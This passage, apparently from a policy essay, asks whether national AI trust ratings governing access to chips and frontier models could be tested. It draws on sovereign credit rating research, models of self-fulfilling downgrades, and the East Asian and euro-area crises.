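Russia's case may be the most relevant to AI. Russia defaulted after it invaded Ukraine and other governments imposed sanctions in response, and little in its public finances a year earlier pointed to either event. S&P's method is built largely for slower processes, such as rising debt. A government with years of good behaviour could likewise decide within days to use a frontier model for cyberattacks or to stop policing chip smugglers. A rater who looked mainly at laws and inspectors would probably miss such a change.

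### Whether ratings add anything to market prices

Credit default swaps (CDS) give investors another source of forecasts. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. The premium, called the CDS spread, rises when traders think default is more likely, and it can change every day.

*Measuring sovereign risk* (Rodríguez, Dandapani and Lawrence, 2019) compared credit default swap (CDS) spreads with sovereign ratings for 54 countries over 12 years. Changes in spreads predicted sovereign events, but changes in ratings did not. Average spreads over the previous three years also explained the variation in average ratings, which suggests that the agencies were following the market. Spreads outperformed ratings by a wider margin when Moody's and S&P disagreed about a country.

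This is strong evidence against relying on downgrades as news, but it tests only rating changes. If a government sits at CCC for two years and then defaults, the agency gets no credit on this test, although its rating had given a clear and correct warning. The accuracy ratio counts such warnings, so agencies can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Yann Le Pallec, then an S&P executive, rejected the comparison with market prices in The Global Treasurer's *Judging the Accuracy of Credit Ratings* (2013). Le Pallec argued that ratings are long-term opinions, that different forces drive market prices, and that a downgrade has not failed just because prices didn't move. An agency would prefer this standard, but spreads do move for reasons unrelated to a borrower's finances, such as investors' general appetite for risk. *Credit Rating Agencies*, a review of the research in the journal *Intereconomics*,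 notes that interest-rate spreads were also bad at predicting some crises.

Binici, Hutchison and Miao (2018), in *Are credit rating agencies discredited?*, found that agencies' announcements still moved credit default swap (CDS) spreads after the global financial crisis, though generally by less than before. A price movement alone does not show whether an announcement gave investors new information, coordinated their behavior or triggered their selling rules.

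Bond spreads put a price on the risk that a government will default, but no market prices the risk that, say, Malaysia will let chips leak to China. A trust rating might therefore add more information than a credit rating does, since credit ratings trail a better-informed market. But there would also be no market price to check the trust rating against. When Moody's and the bond market disagree about a government, investors know that one of them is wrong and can look closer.

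### What an AI trust rating could be checked against

A rating can gain authority long before anyone has shown that it predicts anything. The companion paper by Flandreau and colleagues, *Ratings Performance, Regulation and the Great Depression* (2011), examines how the agencies won their official role in American financial regulation during the 1930s. A major reason was that they seemed free of the conflicts of interest that had discredited other financial firms, not that their forecasts were better. An AI rater with a reputation for independence could win trust in the same way, so it matters what evidence could later prove it wrong.

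For sovereign credit, records of defaults exist outside the rating agencies. The Bank of Canada (2025) maintains a database of sovereign defaults going back to 1960, which anyone can download. The bank estimates that US$425 billion of sovereign debt was in default in 2024, or 0.4% of the world's public debt. That estimate is preliminary, and the bank has revised its total for 2023.

Domestic oversight is one of four kinds of conduct that a trust rating might grade, but it cannot serve as an outcome for testing the rating. Laws and inspectors are a reason to expect fewer incidents, and the test is whether fewer incidents follow. Chip diversion is the most promising candidate, because outsiders can count smuggling convictions, seized shipments, and inspections that find chips missing. Thefts of model weights are harder to count, since even a company that notices one has commercial reasons to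 keep quiet. Someone would also have to decide which country to mark down if a thief in one country took weights from a data centre in another.

Any count of AI incidents depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose that incidents happen at the same rate, 2% a year, in low-rated and high-rated countries. If inspectors catch 80% of them in the low-rated group and 20% in the high-rated group, the recorded rates will be 1.6% and 0.4%. The low-rated countries will seem four times as dangerous only because their ratings led inspectors to look harder there. Credit ratings have a milder version of this problem. S&P Global Ratings warns that its local-currency default rates may be too low, because it is hard to detect a government forcing domestic banks to accept later repayment.

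The count also needs a denominator, such as the number of chips a country buys. A country that buys a hundred times as many chips as its neighbour and loses ten times as many has a higher total but a tenth of the loss rate.

### How long a test would take

Suppose a rater grades 190 countries, with 95 in the low-rated half and 95 in the high-rated half. Suppose also that serious incidents happen each year in 4% of the low-rated countries and 1% of the high-rated ones (these rates are invented for illustration). How many years of data would it take to show that the ratings separate riskier countries from safer ones?

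Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With a simple Poisson approximation, which treats incidents as independent events arriving at a steady rate, the number of years needed is

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (N × (r₁ − r₂)²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly incident rates and N is the number of countries in each group. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

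| Low-rated group | High-rated group | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1% a year | About 5 |
| 0.4% a year | 0.1% a year | About 46 |

Both cases need about 22 incidents in total, and rarer incidents take longer to accumulate. The most serious breaches, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, are presumably the rarest, so a rating would be hardest to test on them. If inspectors find only half of the incidents in each group, the wait also grows, from five years to about nine.

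A rating that separated countries as sharply as S&P's does would take less time to check. With S&P's one-year default rates of 3.3% for speculative grade and 0.04% for investment grade, the same formula gives under three years. But real events do not occur at a steady rate. None of the governments that S&P rated defaulted on foreign-currency debt in 2009, and 4.3% of them did in 2020. S&P's data contain no such defaults between 1975 and 1998, partly because the agency rated few weak governments then. Someone checking its grades at the end of 1998 would have had almost 600 country-years of ratings and no defaults to compare them with.

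Forty-six years is also far longer than any version of the rating would last. Chips, models and the ways to misuse them would change many times in that period, and ideally the rater's method would too.

### Countries that never get the chance

These calculations assume that every country has access. If the rating decides access, low-rated countries may have no chips to divert or weights to lose. A refused country's clean record therefore isn't evidence of how it would have behaved with access, or of whether the refusal was right. Banks face the same missing-outcome problem with loan applicants they turn down.

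A government with a low rating can usually still borrow at a higher interest rate, so lenders can see whether it defaults. Over five years, about five in six governments rated B did not default, which we know only because they were able to borrow. This evidence is incomplete because the weakest governments can lose access to bond markets. An IMF loan may also save a badly rated government from default, making a sound warning look like a false alarm.

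If suppliers refused 80 of the 95 low-rated countries and supplied the other 15, the test would take about 24 years instead of five at the invented rates of 4% and 1%. Suppliers would also have picked those 15 for a reason, perhaps because they accepted inspections or were valuable allies, so their conduct would be a poor guide to that of the other 80. Giving the refused countries remote use of models would produce some evidence about misuse, but not about whether they could guard a warehouse of chips.

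The gap makes only one kind of error visible. If a rater trusts a country that then lets chips leak, there may be a scandal and a court case, but if it marks down a country that would have kept them safe, nobody sees the mistake. A rater that hears only about the first kind of error has good reason to grade harshly, and it could never tell from the data that it had gone too far.

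## Economic models: when a rating brings about its own forecast

Checking ratings against later defaults only works if the ratings did not cause the defaults. If a low rating drives lenders away and the government then runs out of money, the default counts as a correct forecast even though the rating helped cause it. Economists have modelled how this could happen, first without rating agencies and then with them. They disagree about whether a rater makes matters worse, and several of their assumptions fit access to AI poorly.

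### One government, two correct ratings

Suppose a government owes 100 and can raise at most 4 a year for interest. If lenders charge 3%, the interest is 3 a year and the government pays it. If they charge 6%, the interest is 6 a year and the government defaults. A high rating that persuades lenders to accept 3% turns out correct, and so does a low rating that makes them ask for 6%, although the government's taxes and spending are the same in both cases.

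The example has a flaw, because nobody would lend at 6% to a government that is certain to default at that rate. Adding uncertainty fixes this. Suppose the government can raise 10 for interest in a normal year but only 4 in a bad one, and the probability of a bad year is 5%. Suppose also that lenders recover 46 of every 100 they lent if the government defaults, and that they could earn 3% elsewhere without risk. At 3%, the government pays even in a bad year, so lenders accept that rate. At 6%, it defaults in a bad year, and a lender can expect 0.95 × 106 + 0.05 × 46 = 103, the same as from the safe investment. Each rate fairly compensates lenders for the risk at that rate. The low rating now forecasts a 5% chance of default and the high rating forecasts none, and whichever the agency publishes is accurate.

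How much the government owes decides whether there are two outcomes at all.

| Debt | Interest at 3% | Interest at 6% | Rates lenders could settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 3 | 3% only |
| 100 | 3 | 6 | 3% or 6% |
| 150 | 4.5 | 9 | 6% only |
| 200 | 6 | 12 | None |

*Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* (Ayres, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) derives the same pattern from a two-period model. The mechanism comes from *Servicing the Public Debt* (Calvo, 1988), which showed that government bonds can produce several self-consistent outcomes when a government may repudiate its debt, openly or through inflation. Calvo also found that a ceiling on interest rates could remove the problem. In the example, a ceiling of 4% would be enough, because the government can always pay that rate.

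The result depends on what the government fixes when it borrows. In the example, it needs 100 today and accepts whatever rate lenders ask. If it instead promised to repay 103 next year and let lenders bid for that promise, they would know it could find the extra 3 even in a bad year and would have no reason to bid low. Most models of sovereign default make this second assumption, so they have only one outcome. The result also requires a future with distinct good and bad times. Ayres and colleagues estimate that growth in Argentina, Brazil, Italy, Portugal and Spain does alternate between long spells of each. In their simulations, pessimism alone can raise interest rates only during a long stagnation, but its effect is then large. Making lenders more optimistic, with nothing else changed, turned their simulated Argentina from a serial defaulter into a country that hardly ever defaults.

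Lenders can also refuse to lend at any interest rate, a danger called rollover risk. *Multiplicity in Sovereign Default Models* distinguishes it from Calvo's interest-rate risk. The government described earlier, which owes 100 this year and has 40 in reserves, faces rollover risk because it must borrow the other 60. Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis*, call the range of debts where lenders' refusal can cause a default the crisis zone. Inside it, a government prefers to repay if it can sell new bonds and to default if it cannot. If only 30 of the 100 fell due this year, the government could repay from its reserves even if no one lent to it, so longer maturities shrink the zone. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Cole and Kehoe, 1998) adds that a government inside the zone has good reason to reduce its debt until it leaves, though it may do so slowly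 if the debt is high or a crisis seems unlikely.

These models don't include rating agencies. In Kehoe and Cole's model, the outcome depends on a "sunspot", a random event that all lenders see but that is unrelated to the government's finances. A downgrade could play the same role, whether or not one did in East Asia or the euro area.

### A rating as a focal point

A rating could also keep lenders in the good outcome. In *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) argue that a rating serves as a focal point, which each investor follows because they expect the others to. Their model is about companies. An earlier version by Boot and Milbourn (2002) is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

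In a simple example, every company needs to borrow 100. Six in ten can choose between a safe project that returns 195 for certain and a risky one that returns 240 half the time and otherwise nothing. The other four in ten have only the risky project, and lenders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart. If lenders expect the companies with a choice to pick the safe project, they ask for 125 back, which covers their losses on the rest. A company that owes 125 keeps 70 from the safe project and an average of 57.5 from the risky one, so it picks the safe one, as lenders expected. If lenders expect it to pick the risky project, they ask for 200. The safe project would then leave it with nothing and the risky one with an average of 20, so it picks the risky one, again as lenders expected.

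Suppose pension funds may lend only to companies with a "safe" rating, and they trust the rating and ask for 125. If these funds supply more than two-thirds of the money, the company's total repayment is low enough that it plays safe even if every other lender asks for 200. The other lenders can work this out, so they ask for 125 too.

The agency needs no private information for this. Its rating depends on the company's promise to limit its risks, and it can use a watch notice to hold the company to that promise. Boot and Milbourn give the example of Moody's, which downgraded the telecoms companies KPN and France Telecom in September 2000 and gave them 12 to 18 months to cut their debts enough to match the new ratings.

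The scheme fails if too few investors are bound to follow the rating. With these numbers it also fails if fewer than a third of companies have a safe project, because lenders would then have to ask for more than 150 and every company would gamble. Boot and Milbourn add that a rating is most useful when investors disagree, but that investors may stop following it if they disagree too much. Mechanical reliance on ratings looks better in this model than it usually does, because the pension funds' rule sustains the good outcome, but the same rule would force all the funds out at once after a downgrade.

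### Adding a rater to a debt rollover

Carlson and Hale (2005), in *Courage to Capital*, find that a rater can create the problem it solves in Boot and colleagues' model. In Carlson and Hale's model, a government can repay a share θ of its debt from its own resources and needs investors to renew the rest. An investor who withdraws gets its money back, while one who renews earns more if enough others renew and loses everything otherwise. If everybody knew θ and it lay between 0 and 1, two outcomes would be possible, a general renewal and a run.

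Private information can remove one of them. If each investor has its own imprecise estimate of θ, those with very low estimates withdraw whatever the others do. Investors with slightly higher estimates know this, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning then applies to successively higher estimates. Investors with very high estimates renew whatever the others do, and the reasoning works downward from them in the same way. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, and the government survives if θ is above it. Economists call this kind of model a global game.

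The argument works only if private estimates are precise enough compared with what everybody knows. Let γ stand for the precision of common knowledge and β for that of private estimates, where a higher figure means smaller errors. There is a single outcome if

β ≥ γ² / 2π

A rating adds to common knowledge. If the agency's announcement has precision α, the condition becomes

β ≥ (γ + α)² / 2π

Carlson and Hale estimate γ at about 2.1 from two decades of S&P ratings, so without a rater β needs to be only about 0.7 for a single outcome. If the rater is as precise as existing common knowledge, γ + α is twice γ and the required β quadruples to about 2.8. Investors whose precision lies between 0.7 and 2.8 face one outcome without a rater and two stable ones with one. The rating makes a run possible again because each investor knows that all the others have read it.

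If investors' own research is good enough, the model still has only one outcome when a rating agency is added. The rating then shifts the threshold, so a good enough rating makes default less likely and a bad one makes it more likely. The published version, *Rating Agencies and Sovereign Debt Rollover* (2006), therefore finds no simple rule for whether an agency raises or lowers the risk of default. The model assumes that the agency announces whatever it observes, without considering the effect of doing so.

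Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2016), in *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises*, drop that last assumption. The rating agency in their model wants a record of correct predictions, knows that its rating affects the outcome, and gives whichever of two ratings, good or bad, is more likely to come true. Investors know this and interpret the rating accordingly. The key quantity is λ, the minimum chance of repayment at which an investor will renew a loan. It is high when investors badly need cash. Without a rating agency, the government defaults if its reserves cover less than a share λ of the debt falling due.

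When λ is high, only investors whose own estimates are very favourable will renew. A good rating adds little to what they already believe, but a bad one contradicts it. For example, if λ = 0.8 and the agency's and investors' estimates have the same margin of error, three times the debt falling due, the model's formulas put the default threshold at about 0.88 after a bad rating and leave it at 0.80 after a good one. A government with reserves worth 85% of that debt would then default after a bad rating, but would survive with a good rating or no rater at all.

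These results reverse when cash is plentiful, because a good rating then has the larger effect. The published version, *Credit Rating and Debt Crises* (2018), calls the effect of ratings procyclical because an agency raises the risk of default when that risk is already high and lowers it when it is low. In hard times, an agency that only wants to be right will also give more bad ratings than an outside observer with the same information, since a bad rating then does more than a good one to bring about its own forecast. Holden and colleagues doubt that a government could fix this by ordering agencies to be more lenient in a crisis, because investors would give less weight to the lenient ratings.

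The result disappears if the agency is poorly informed. Once its margin of error is at least twice an investor's, ratings change nothing. If the agency is very well informed, several outcomes become possible again, and the procyclical pattern need not hold in all of them. The proof also depends on the enormous margin of error in the example. At λ = 0.8, investors' estimates must be able to miss by more than twice the debt falling due, which seems unrealistic for professional bond investors. The intuition about who is surprised by a bad rating seems more reliable than the proof.

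### When the rating sets the interest bill

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011; journal version 2013) describes how a low rating can bring about its own forecast without a panic among lenders. A company has a contract under which it pays more interest when its rating falls. Its owners keep paying until the company's income no longer makes that worthwhile. A lower rating raises the interest bill, so the owners stop paying sooner, which justifies the lower rating.

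The agency aims only for accuracy, meaning that each grade should match a stated range of default probabilities, and several rating policies can achieve this. Manso calls the most generous of them "soft" and the harshest "tough". In one of Manso's numerical cases, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's assets under the tough policy and close to zero under the soft one. Investors could not tell from the agency's track record that it had chosen the worse policy. Small shocks can also move a company from one outcome to the other, so a well-rated borrower may drop many notches after minor bad news.

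Agencies have struggled with this circularity in practice. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, S&P explained why it usually ignored contract clauses that a downgrade would trigger: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It later corrected that position. Moody's decided to test whether companies could survive if such clauses took effect. Manso objects that failing the test proves only that a tough outcome exists, and that a generous rating might be just as accurate. He proposes that the borrower pay the agency a small fee for as long as the borrower stays solvent, which would give the agency a reason to prefer the soft policy. This is a partial defence of issuer-pays that holds only while the fee is too small to tempt the agency into inaccuracy.

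If the interest rate is fixed, there is no feedback and only one rating policy is accurate. Manso proves that there can also be a single outcome when interest depends on the rating, if the company's income fluctuates with no tendency to return to an average.

Adding a second agency does not necessarily help. If contracts use the lower of two ratings, only the tough outcome remains possible, because either agency can bring it about alone and make the other look inaccurate. If they use the higher rating, only the soft outcome remains possible. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

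### A country at the cutoff

Not all of these mechanisms would apply to AI access. The rollover models need many lenders who must each guess what the others will do, and frontier AI has only a few suppliers. Manso's feedback requires only that a rating change how others treat the rated party, and that this treatment change how the party behaves. A national AI trust rating that governed access would meet the first condition by design.

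Suppose a rater scores countries from 0 to 100 and suppliers grant access to those scoring 60 or above. A country that would score 65 with access and 55 without it will keep whichever status it starts with, even though the rater measures it correctly at each review.

The country is trapped only if the cutoff is above its score without access and no higher than its score with access. At a cutoff of 50 it qualifies even if it starts without access, and at 70 it loses access even if it starts with it. If access added 10 points to every country's score, and 190 countries' scores without access were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 19 countries would be trapped at a cutoff of 60. Halving the effect of access would halve that number, which is one argument for graduated access.

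For those countries, the initial grouping would matter a great deal, and it might be close to arbitrary. The Diffusion Rule put Spain and Portugal in different groups. If access had depended on a score like this one, the two countries could have diverged afterwards, making the original distinction seem justified.

A temporary setback could also have lasting effects. Say a scandal costs the country 6 points while it has access. Its score drops to 59, it loses access, and the score falls to 49. When the scandal fades, the score recovers only to 55. To regain access, the country must gain another 5 points through its own efforts, much as a government in Cole and Kehoe's crisis zone has to pay down debt. Access would then add its usual 10 points, giving the country a comfortable margin.

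Measurement errors can let a country out of the trap. If the rater's yearly scores carry random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, a country whose true score is 55 has about a 16% chance each year of scoring the 60 or above needed for access. It would wait a little over six years on average to get in by luck, which is a long time to go without frontier AI but not permanent exclusion. A country that already has access would lose it by bad luck just as often.

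Using several raters would bring back Manso's problem. If suppliers went by the lowest score, any one rater could keep the country out by giving it a 55, and that score would then turn out to be accurate. Raters also have reason to be harsh, since their wrongful refusals never come to light.

### Whether access makes a country more trustworthy

All of this assumes that access raises the score. The equivalent assumption for debt is that lower interest rates make a government more likely to repay, which is nearly a matter of arithmetic, since paying 3% is easier than paying 6%. Yet even for debt, the threat of high rates can improve behaviour. In Ayres and colleagues' model, a government often keeps its borrowing just below the level that would make its interest rate jump.

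Access could well make a country safer. Its officials and engineers could test models jointly with the supplier and learn what to look for. Its companies could use strong models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, as the organisations that received Anthropic's Mythos 5 were doing. Its government would also have a reason to pay for customs inspectors, for fear of losing its chips. This last benefit may not require access, because an excluded country just below the cutoff has much the same reason to hire inspectors. If hiring them takes its score past 60, the country is not trapped by its low rating.

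It is just as easy to argue the opposite, that access to chips and models creates risk. A country cannot divert advanced chips or let model weights leak if it has none. The five countries named in the November 2026 licence rule could not have hosted Chinese companies' computing without chips. A model that can find weaknesses so they can be repaired can also help its user attack somebody else's system.

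If the numbers were reversed, so that the country scored 55 with access and 65 without, its status would change every year under yearly reviews. Starting outside, it would score 65 and be let in, then score 55 and be put out, then score 65 again. The country would not be trapped, because neither status confirms itself, but no data centre operator could plan around such a rule. Suppliers would also withdraw access each time just after the money had been spent.

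The direction may depend on what the rater counts. Suppose the score combines safeguards, such as laws and inspectors, with a record of incidents, and that access raises the country's safeguards score from 50 to 80 but lowers its record score from 60 to 50.

| Weight on safeguards | Weight on record | Score without access | Score with access | Result at a cutoff of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55 | 65 | Trap |
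| 25% | 75% | 57.5 | 57.5 | Always out |
| 10% | 90% | 59 | 53 | Always out |

The country behaves the same way in all three rows. With the first set of weights, its access depends on its history, and with the others it never qualifies. If the cutoff were 55, the country in the last row would alternately gain and lose access, since 59 passes and 53 does not. Counting incidents per chip rather than per country would also change the results, because access would then lower the country's record by less.

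No study appears to have measured whether access raises or lowers a country's trustworthiness. Finding that countries tend to keep their status would not settle the question, because status would also persist if some countries were simply safer than others. A proper test would need a change in access unrelated to a country's conduct, and trustworthiness scores from before and after it. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models was such a change, but it lasted eighteen days and no one was scoring countries' trustworthiness at the time.

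## Crisis histories: East Asia in 1997–98 and the euro area in 2009–12

The models show how a downgrade could cause the default it forecasts, but they don't show that this has ever happened. The obvious places to look for evidence are two crises in which agencies cut several governments' ratings by many notches within months. Economists broadly agree that the agencies were late to downgrade in both crises, but disagree about whether they then cut ratings too far and how much harm that did.

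### Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea

On 2 July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht, and investors began pulling money out of much of East Asia. *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz, 1999) lists what the agencies did next. The table gives the grade at the end of each month in which an agency made a change.

| Country | Moody's | Notches | S&P | Notches |
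|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | A2, then A3 (April 1997), Baa1 (October), Baa3 (November), Ba1 (December) | 5 | A, then A- (September 1997), BBB (October), BBB- (January 1998) | 4 |
| Indonesia | Baa3, then Ba1 (December 1997), B2 (January 1998), B3 (March) | 6 | BBB, then BB+ (December 1997), B (January 1998), B- (March), CCC+ (May) | 8 |
| South Korea | A1, then A3 (November 1997), Ba1 (December) | 6 | AA-, then A+ (October 1997), A- (November), B+ (December) | 10 |

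Only one downgrade, Moody's cut to Thailand in April 1997, came before the baht fell. S&P did not downgrade Thailand until 3 September. South Korea's rating fell fastest, losing ten notches at S&P in about two months and twelve at Fitch. The agencies also disagreed about how bad things were. At the end of 1997, Moody's rated South Korea one notch below investment grade, five notches above Fitch's B-.

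The agencies admitted that they had missed the East Asian crisis. They said in their defence that earlier crises had begun with government overspending, whereas East Asian budgets were in order and the trouble started with private borrowers. Afterwards, Fitch and Moody's both stressed short-term foreign debt, and Moody's adopted an indicator that compares this debt with a country's reserves.

Ferri and colleagues compare these cuts with what followed Mexico's crisis of 1994–95. No country in their comparison lost investment grade then, but five did between 1996 and 1998. Two of the five, India and Slovakia, were not at the centre of the Asian crisis, and Moody's cut one of them by only one notch and the other by only two.

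### Whether the Asian cuts were too deep

Judging whether a rating is too low requires an estimate of what it should have been. Ferri and colleagues turned Moody's grades into numbers, with 100 for Aaa and five points less for each notch below it. For 17 countries between 1989 and 1998, they estimated how these numbers depended on income per head, growth, inflation, the budget, the current account, foreign debt and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They then calculated the rating that each country's figures would normally earn. A second version replaced total foreign debt with short-term debt relative to reserves.

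Before the crisis, South Korea's actual rating was about two notches above its calculated rating, and Thailand's was one to two notches above. In 1997 the actual ratings fell much further than the calculated ones. Neither country should have lost investment grade under either version of the calculation. Ferri and colleagues call such ratings procyclical because they add to both the boom and the bust.

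The gap between actual and calculated ratings narrowed in 1998 as the calculated ratings fell too. Ferri and colleagues suspect a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the downgrades damaged the economies until the economic figures matched the lower ratings. But the same pattern would appear if the agencies had correctly foreseen a deep recession.

They propose that concern for reputation explains the harshness, but they did not test this. In their account, an agency that has just missed a crisis has reason to look strict, while one with a high reputation can risk being lenient.

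The benchmark is the weak point because the model explains only about a third of the variation in ratings. Anything else an agency knew about a country therefore shows up as unjustified harshness or generosity.

Mora (2006), in *Sovereign credit ratings: Guilty beyond reasonable doubt?*, made a similar comparison but reached a different conclusion. D'Agostino and Lennkh (2016) summarise the result in *Euro Area Sovereign Ratings*. Mora agreed that ratings had been too high before the crisis but did not find them too low during it. Ratings looked sticky, moving less than the figures did. Mora doubted that agencies had made the boom and bust worse, since the agencies were reacting to news.

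Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a good reason for a downgrade. Mora found that ratings also respond to a country's default history and its recent bond spreads, which Ferri and colleagues left out of their model. Suppose a country's economic figures point to A-, its bond spreads are typical of a BB+ country, and the agency rates it BB+. The rating is four notches too low judged by the economic figures alone, but it may be about right once the spread is included.

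Both comparisons have merit. Spreads contain information that annual statistics miss, because traders react to news long before it shows up in official figures. But if an earlier downgrade helped push the spread up, a benchmark that includes the spread will count damage the agency caused as a reason for the next downgrade.

The other difference is statistical. Mora also tried country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline rating to account for things the data do not capture, such as the quality of its institutions. Ratings then looked neither procyclical nor sticky. Kaminsky and Schmukler report that a 2001 draft of Mora's paper had accepted that ratings were procyclical and questioned only whether they had made borrowing more expensive or harder to obtain. Since one author's conclusions about one crisis could change that much, the result probably depends a good deal on the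 specification.

El-Shagi (2010), in *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, points out that agencies cut most of the Asian ratings shortly before the crisis ended, and some after recovery had begun, which makes it hard to blame them for speeding up the crisis. This is a good argument against the idea that ratings started the collapse, but a weaker one against the claim that they prolonged it, because it is debatable when the crisis ended.

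By contrast, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Add to the Dynamics of Emerging Market Crises* (Kraeussl 2003) found that agencies substantially influenced the size and volatility of lending to emerging markets, more so when they cut ratings. *Credit rating agencies and developing economies* (Griffith-Jones and Kraemer 2021) still lists procyclical ratings among the four main problems that agencies pose for poorer countries.

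### Greece, Portugal and Ireland

Greece's crisis began in October 2009, when a new government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, up from an earlier official figure of 3.7%. Moody's put the country's rating under review that month. Moody's cut the ratings of the first three countries to need rescue loans as follows, with the number of notches in brackets.

| Country | Before | Moody's cuts | Total |
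|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | A1 | A2, December 2009 (1); A3, April 2010 (1); Ba1, June 2010 (4); B1, March 2011 (3); Caa1, June 2011 (3); Ca, July 2011 (3); C, March 2012 (1) | 16 |
| Portugal | Aa2 | A1, July 2010 (2); A3, March 2011 (2); Baa1, April 2011 (1); Ba2, July 2011 (4); Ba3, February 2012 (1) | 10 |
| Ireland | Aaa | Aa1, July 2009 (1); Aa2, July 2010 (1); Baa1, December 2010 (5); Baa3, April 2011 (2); Ba1, July 2011 (1) | 10 |

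European governments and the IMF agreed to rescue Greece in May 2010, Ireland in November 2010 and Portugal in the spring of 2011. Moody's made its largest single cut to each country's rating within three months after the rescue, so these cuts cannot have caused the loss of lenders that made the rescues necessary. S&P acted sooner on Greece, cutting its rating to BB+ on 27 April 2010, days before the rescue.

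### The extra 2.3 notches

Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs*, asked whether the agencies had rated Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain (the "PIGS" of the title) lower than their finances justified. They estimated how Fitch's year-end ratings of 26 OECD countries from 1999 to 2010 depended on growth, income, the budget, debt, inflation, the previous year's bond yield and membership of the euro. They then looked for differences in the crisis years of 2009 and 2010 that these factors did not explain.

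All 26 countries were rated about one notch lower in those two years than the model predicted from their figures. The four were rated a further 2.3 notches lower, although they had received no special treatment before. The model usually came within one notch of the actual rating, so 2.3 notches is more than its ordinary error. With country fixed effects, the extra markdown shrinks to 1.3 notches.

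Gärtner and colleagues next asked whether investors reacted to the unexplained part of the ratings. They estimate that each notch of unexplained markdown came with 1.35 percentage points of extra spread, or about 3 points for the full 2.3 notches. They conclude that unjustified downgrades could be self-fulfilling even for a fairly healthy country.

The spread result is less informative than it seems. The markdown variable is 2.3 notches in eight observations, covering four countries in 2009 and 2010, and zero everywhere else. It would pick up anything else that raised those countries' spreads in those years, such as fear about Irish banks. Gärtner and colleagues also compared the timing of weekly changes in ratings and spreads, and took the result as evidence that ratings moved spreads. Url (2012), in *Rating Agencies*, objects that such tests are unreliable because ratings change in occasional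 jumps.

Gärtner and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the benchmark, and that a low rating might turn out to be a correct forecast. Greece defaulted in 2012, the year after they published.

### A loop that dies out

Url measured how spreads moved before and after each of the 94 changes that the three agencies made to the same four countries' ratings between December 1994 and July 2011. When a country's spread over German bonds had widened by one percentage point since its last rating change, the agency cut the rating by about 1.3 notches on average. A one-notch cut then added about 0.2 percentage points to the spread within a month and 0.5 within three months.

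On these figures, rating cuts and rising spreads do feed each other, but by less each round. A one-point rise in the spread leads to a 1.3-notch cut, which adds another 0.26 to 0.65 points to the spread, which leads to a smaller cut, and so on. In total, the spread rises by about 1.4 to 2.9 points, including the original point. Url concludes that the effect is too small for a vicious circle, which is right if that means an endless spiral, but at the upper estimate the original rise still nearly triples.

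Url also had to treat four extreme episodes separately to get sound statistical results. In two of them, spreads rose over five points more within three months than the rest of the data would predict. Doing so slightly raised the estimated effect of a rating cut, so Url was not playing down the effect, but if a spiral ever occurred, it would be in episodes like these.

### Separating the figures from the committee

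In *Understanding sovereign rating movements in euro area countries*, Brůha, Karber and colleagues (2017) found that five measures of debt, income, unemployment and governance, together with the previous rating, could reproduce the three agencies' ratings of seven euro countries. The downgrades were broadly in line with the decline in these measures, but they were harsh for Ireland and Spain and did not go far enough for Greece. Brůha and colleagues suggest that the agencies had been too optimistic before 2010, when hardly anyone thought a euro country could default, and were correcting that mistake.

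They also looked at growth and debt in the quarters after rating changes and found no further deterioration after downgrades, which is some evidence that the downgrades were not self-fulfilling. The model's close fit is weaker evidence, because a model that starts from the previous rating will tend to predict a low rating once an agency has assigned one. If the model is also estimated partly on crisis years, its estimate of normal practice will include some of the harshness of those years.

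D'Agostino and Lennkh used Moody's own scorecard as a benchmark instead of estimating one. Moody's published the scorecard's weights and cut-offs in 2013, so they could fill it in for the 19 euro countries from 2005 to 2015, using the statistics available at each date. They treated the gap between the scorecard's result and the actual rating as Moody's judgement.

Seven euro countries whose ratings fell in the crisis, including Greece, Portugal and Ireland, were rated on average three notches higher than their scorecards implied until April 2010, and three notches lower from 2012. The other euro countries' ratings stayed, on average, within one notch of their scorecards throughout.

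The scorecard has its own flaws. It stops registering extra debt once a government owes over 140% of GDP, as Greece did, so it could not reflect further increases in Greek debt. D'Agostino and Lennkh could not reproduce Moody's scores for political and banking risk, so the scorecard probably rates countries with failing banks too highly. They also applied rules published in 2013 to earlier years.

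The studies often disagree about the same country.

| Study | Greece | Portugal | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gärtner and colleagues, Fitch, 2009–10 | 2.3 notches too low, estimated jointly with Spain | Same joint estimate | Same joint estimate |
| D’Agostino and Lennkh, Moody's, after the crisis broke out | 8 to 10 notches below the scorecard, which had reached its limit | 2 to 3 notches below | About right |
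| Brůha and colleagues, all three agencies, from 2010 | Too high | About right | Too low |

D'Agostino and Lennkh report that Vernazza and Nielsen (2015) similarly split the ratings of advanced and emerging economies from 1996 to 2013 into a part explained by economic figures and a part left to judgement. The economic part helped to predict defaults. The judgement part did not help a year or more ahead, and over three years it pointed in the wrong direction. This is the most damaging result for the agencies because it tests their judgement against actual defaults rather than another model, but the number of defaults is small.

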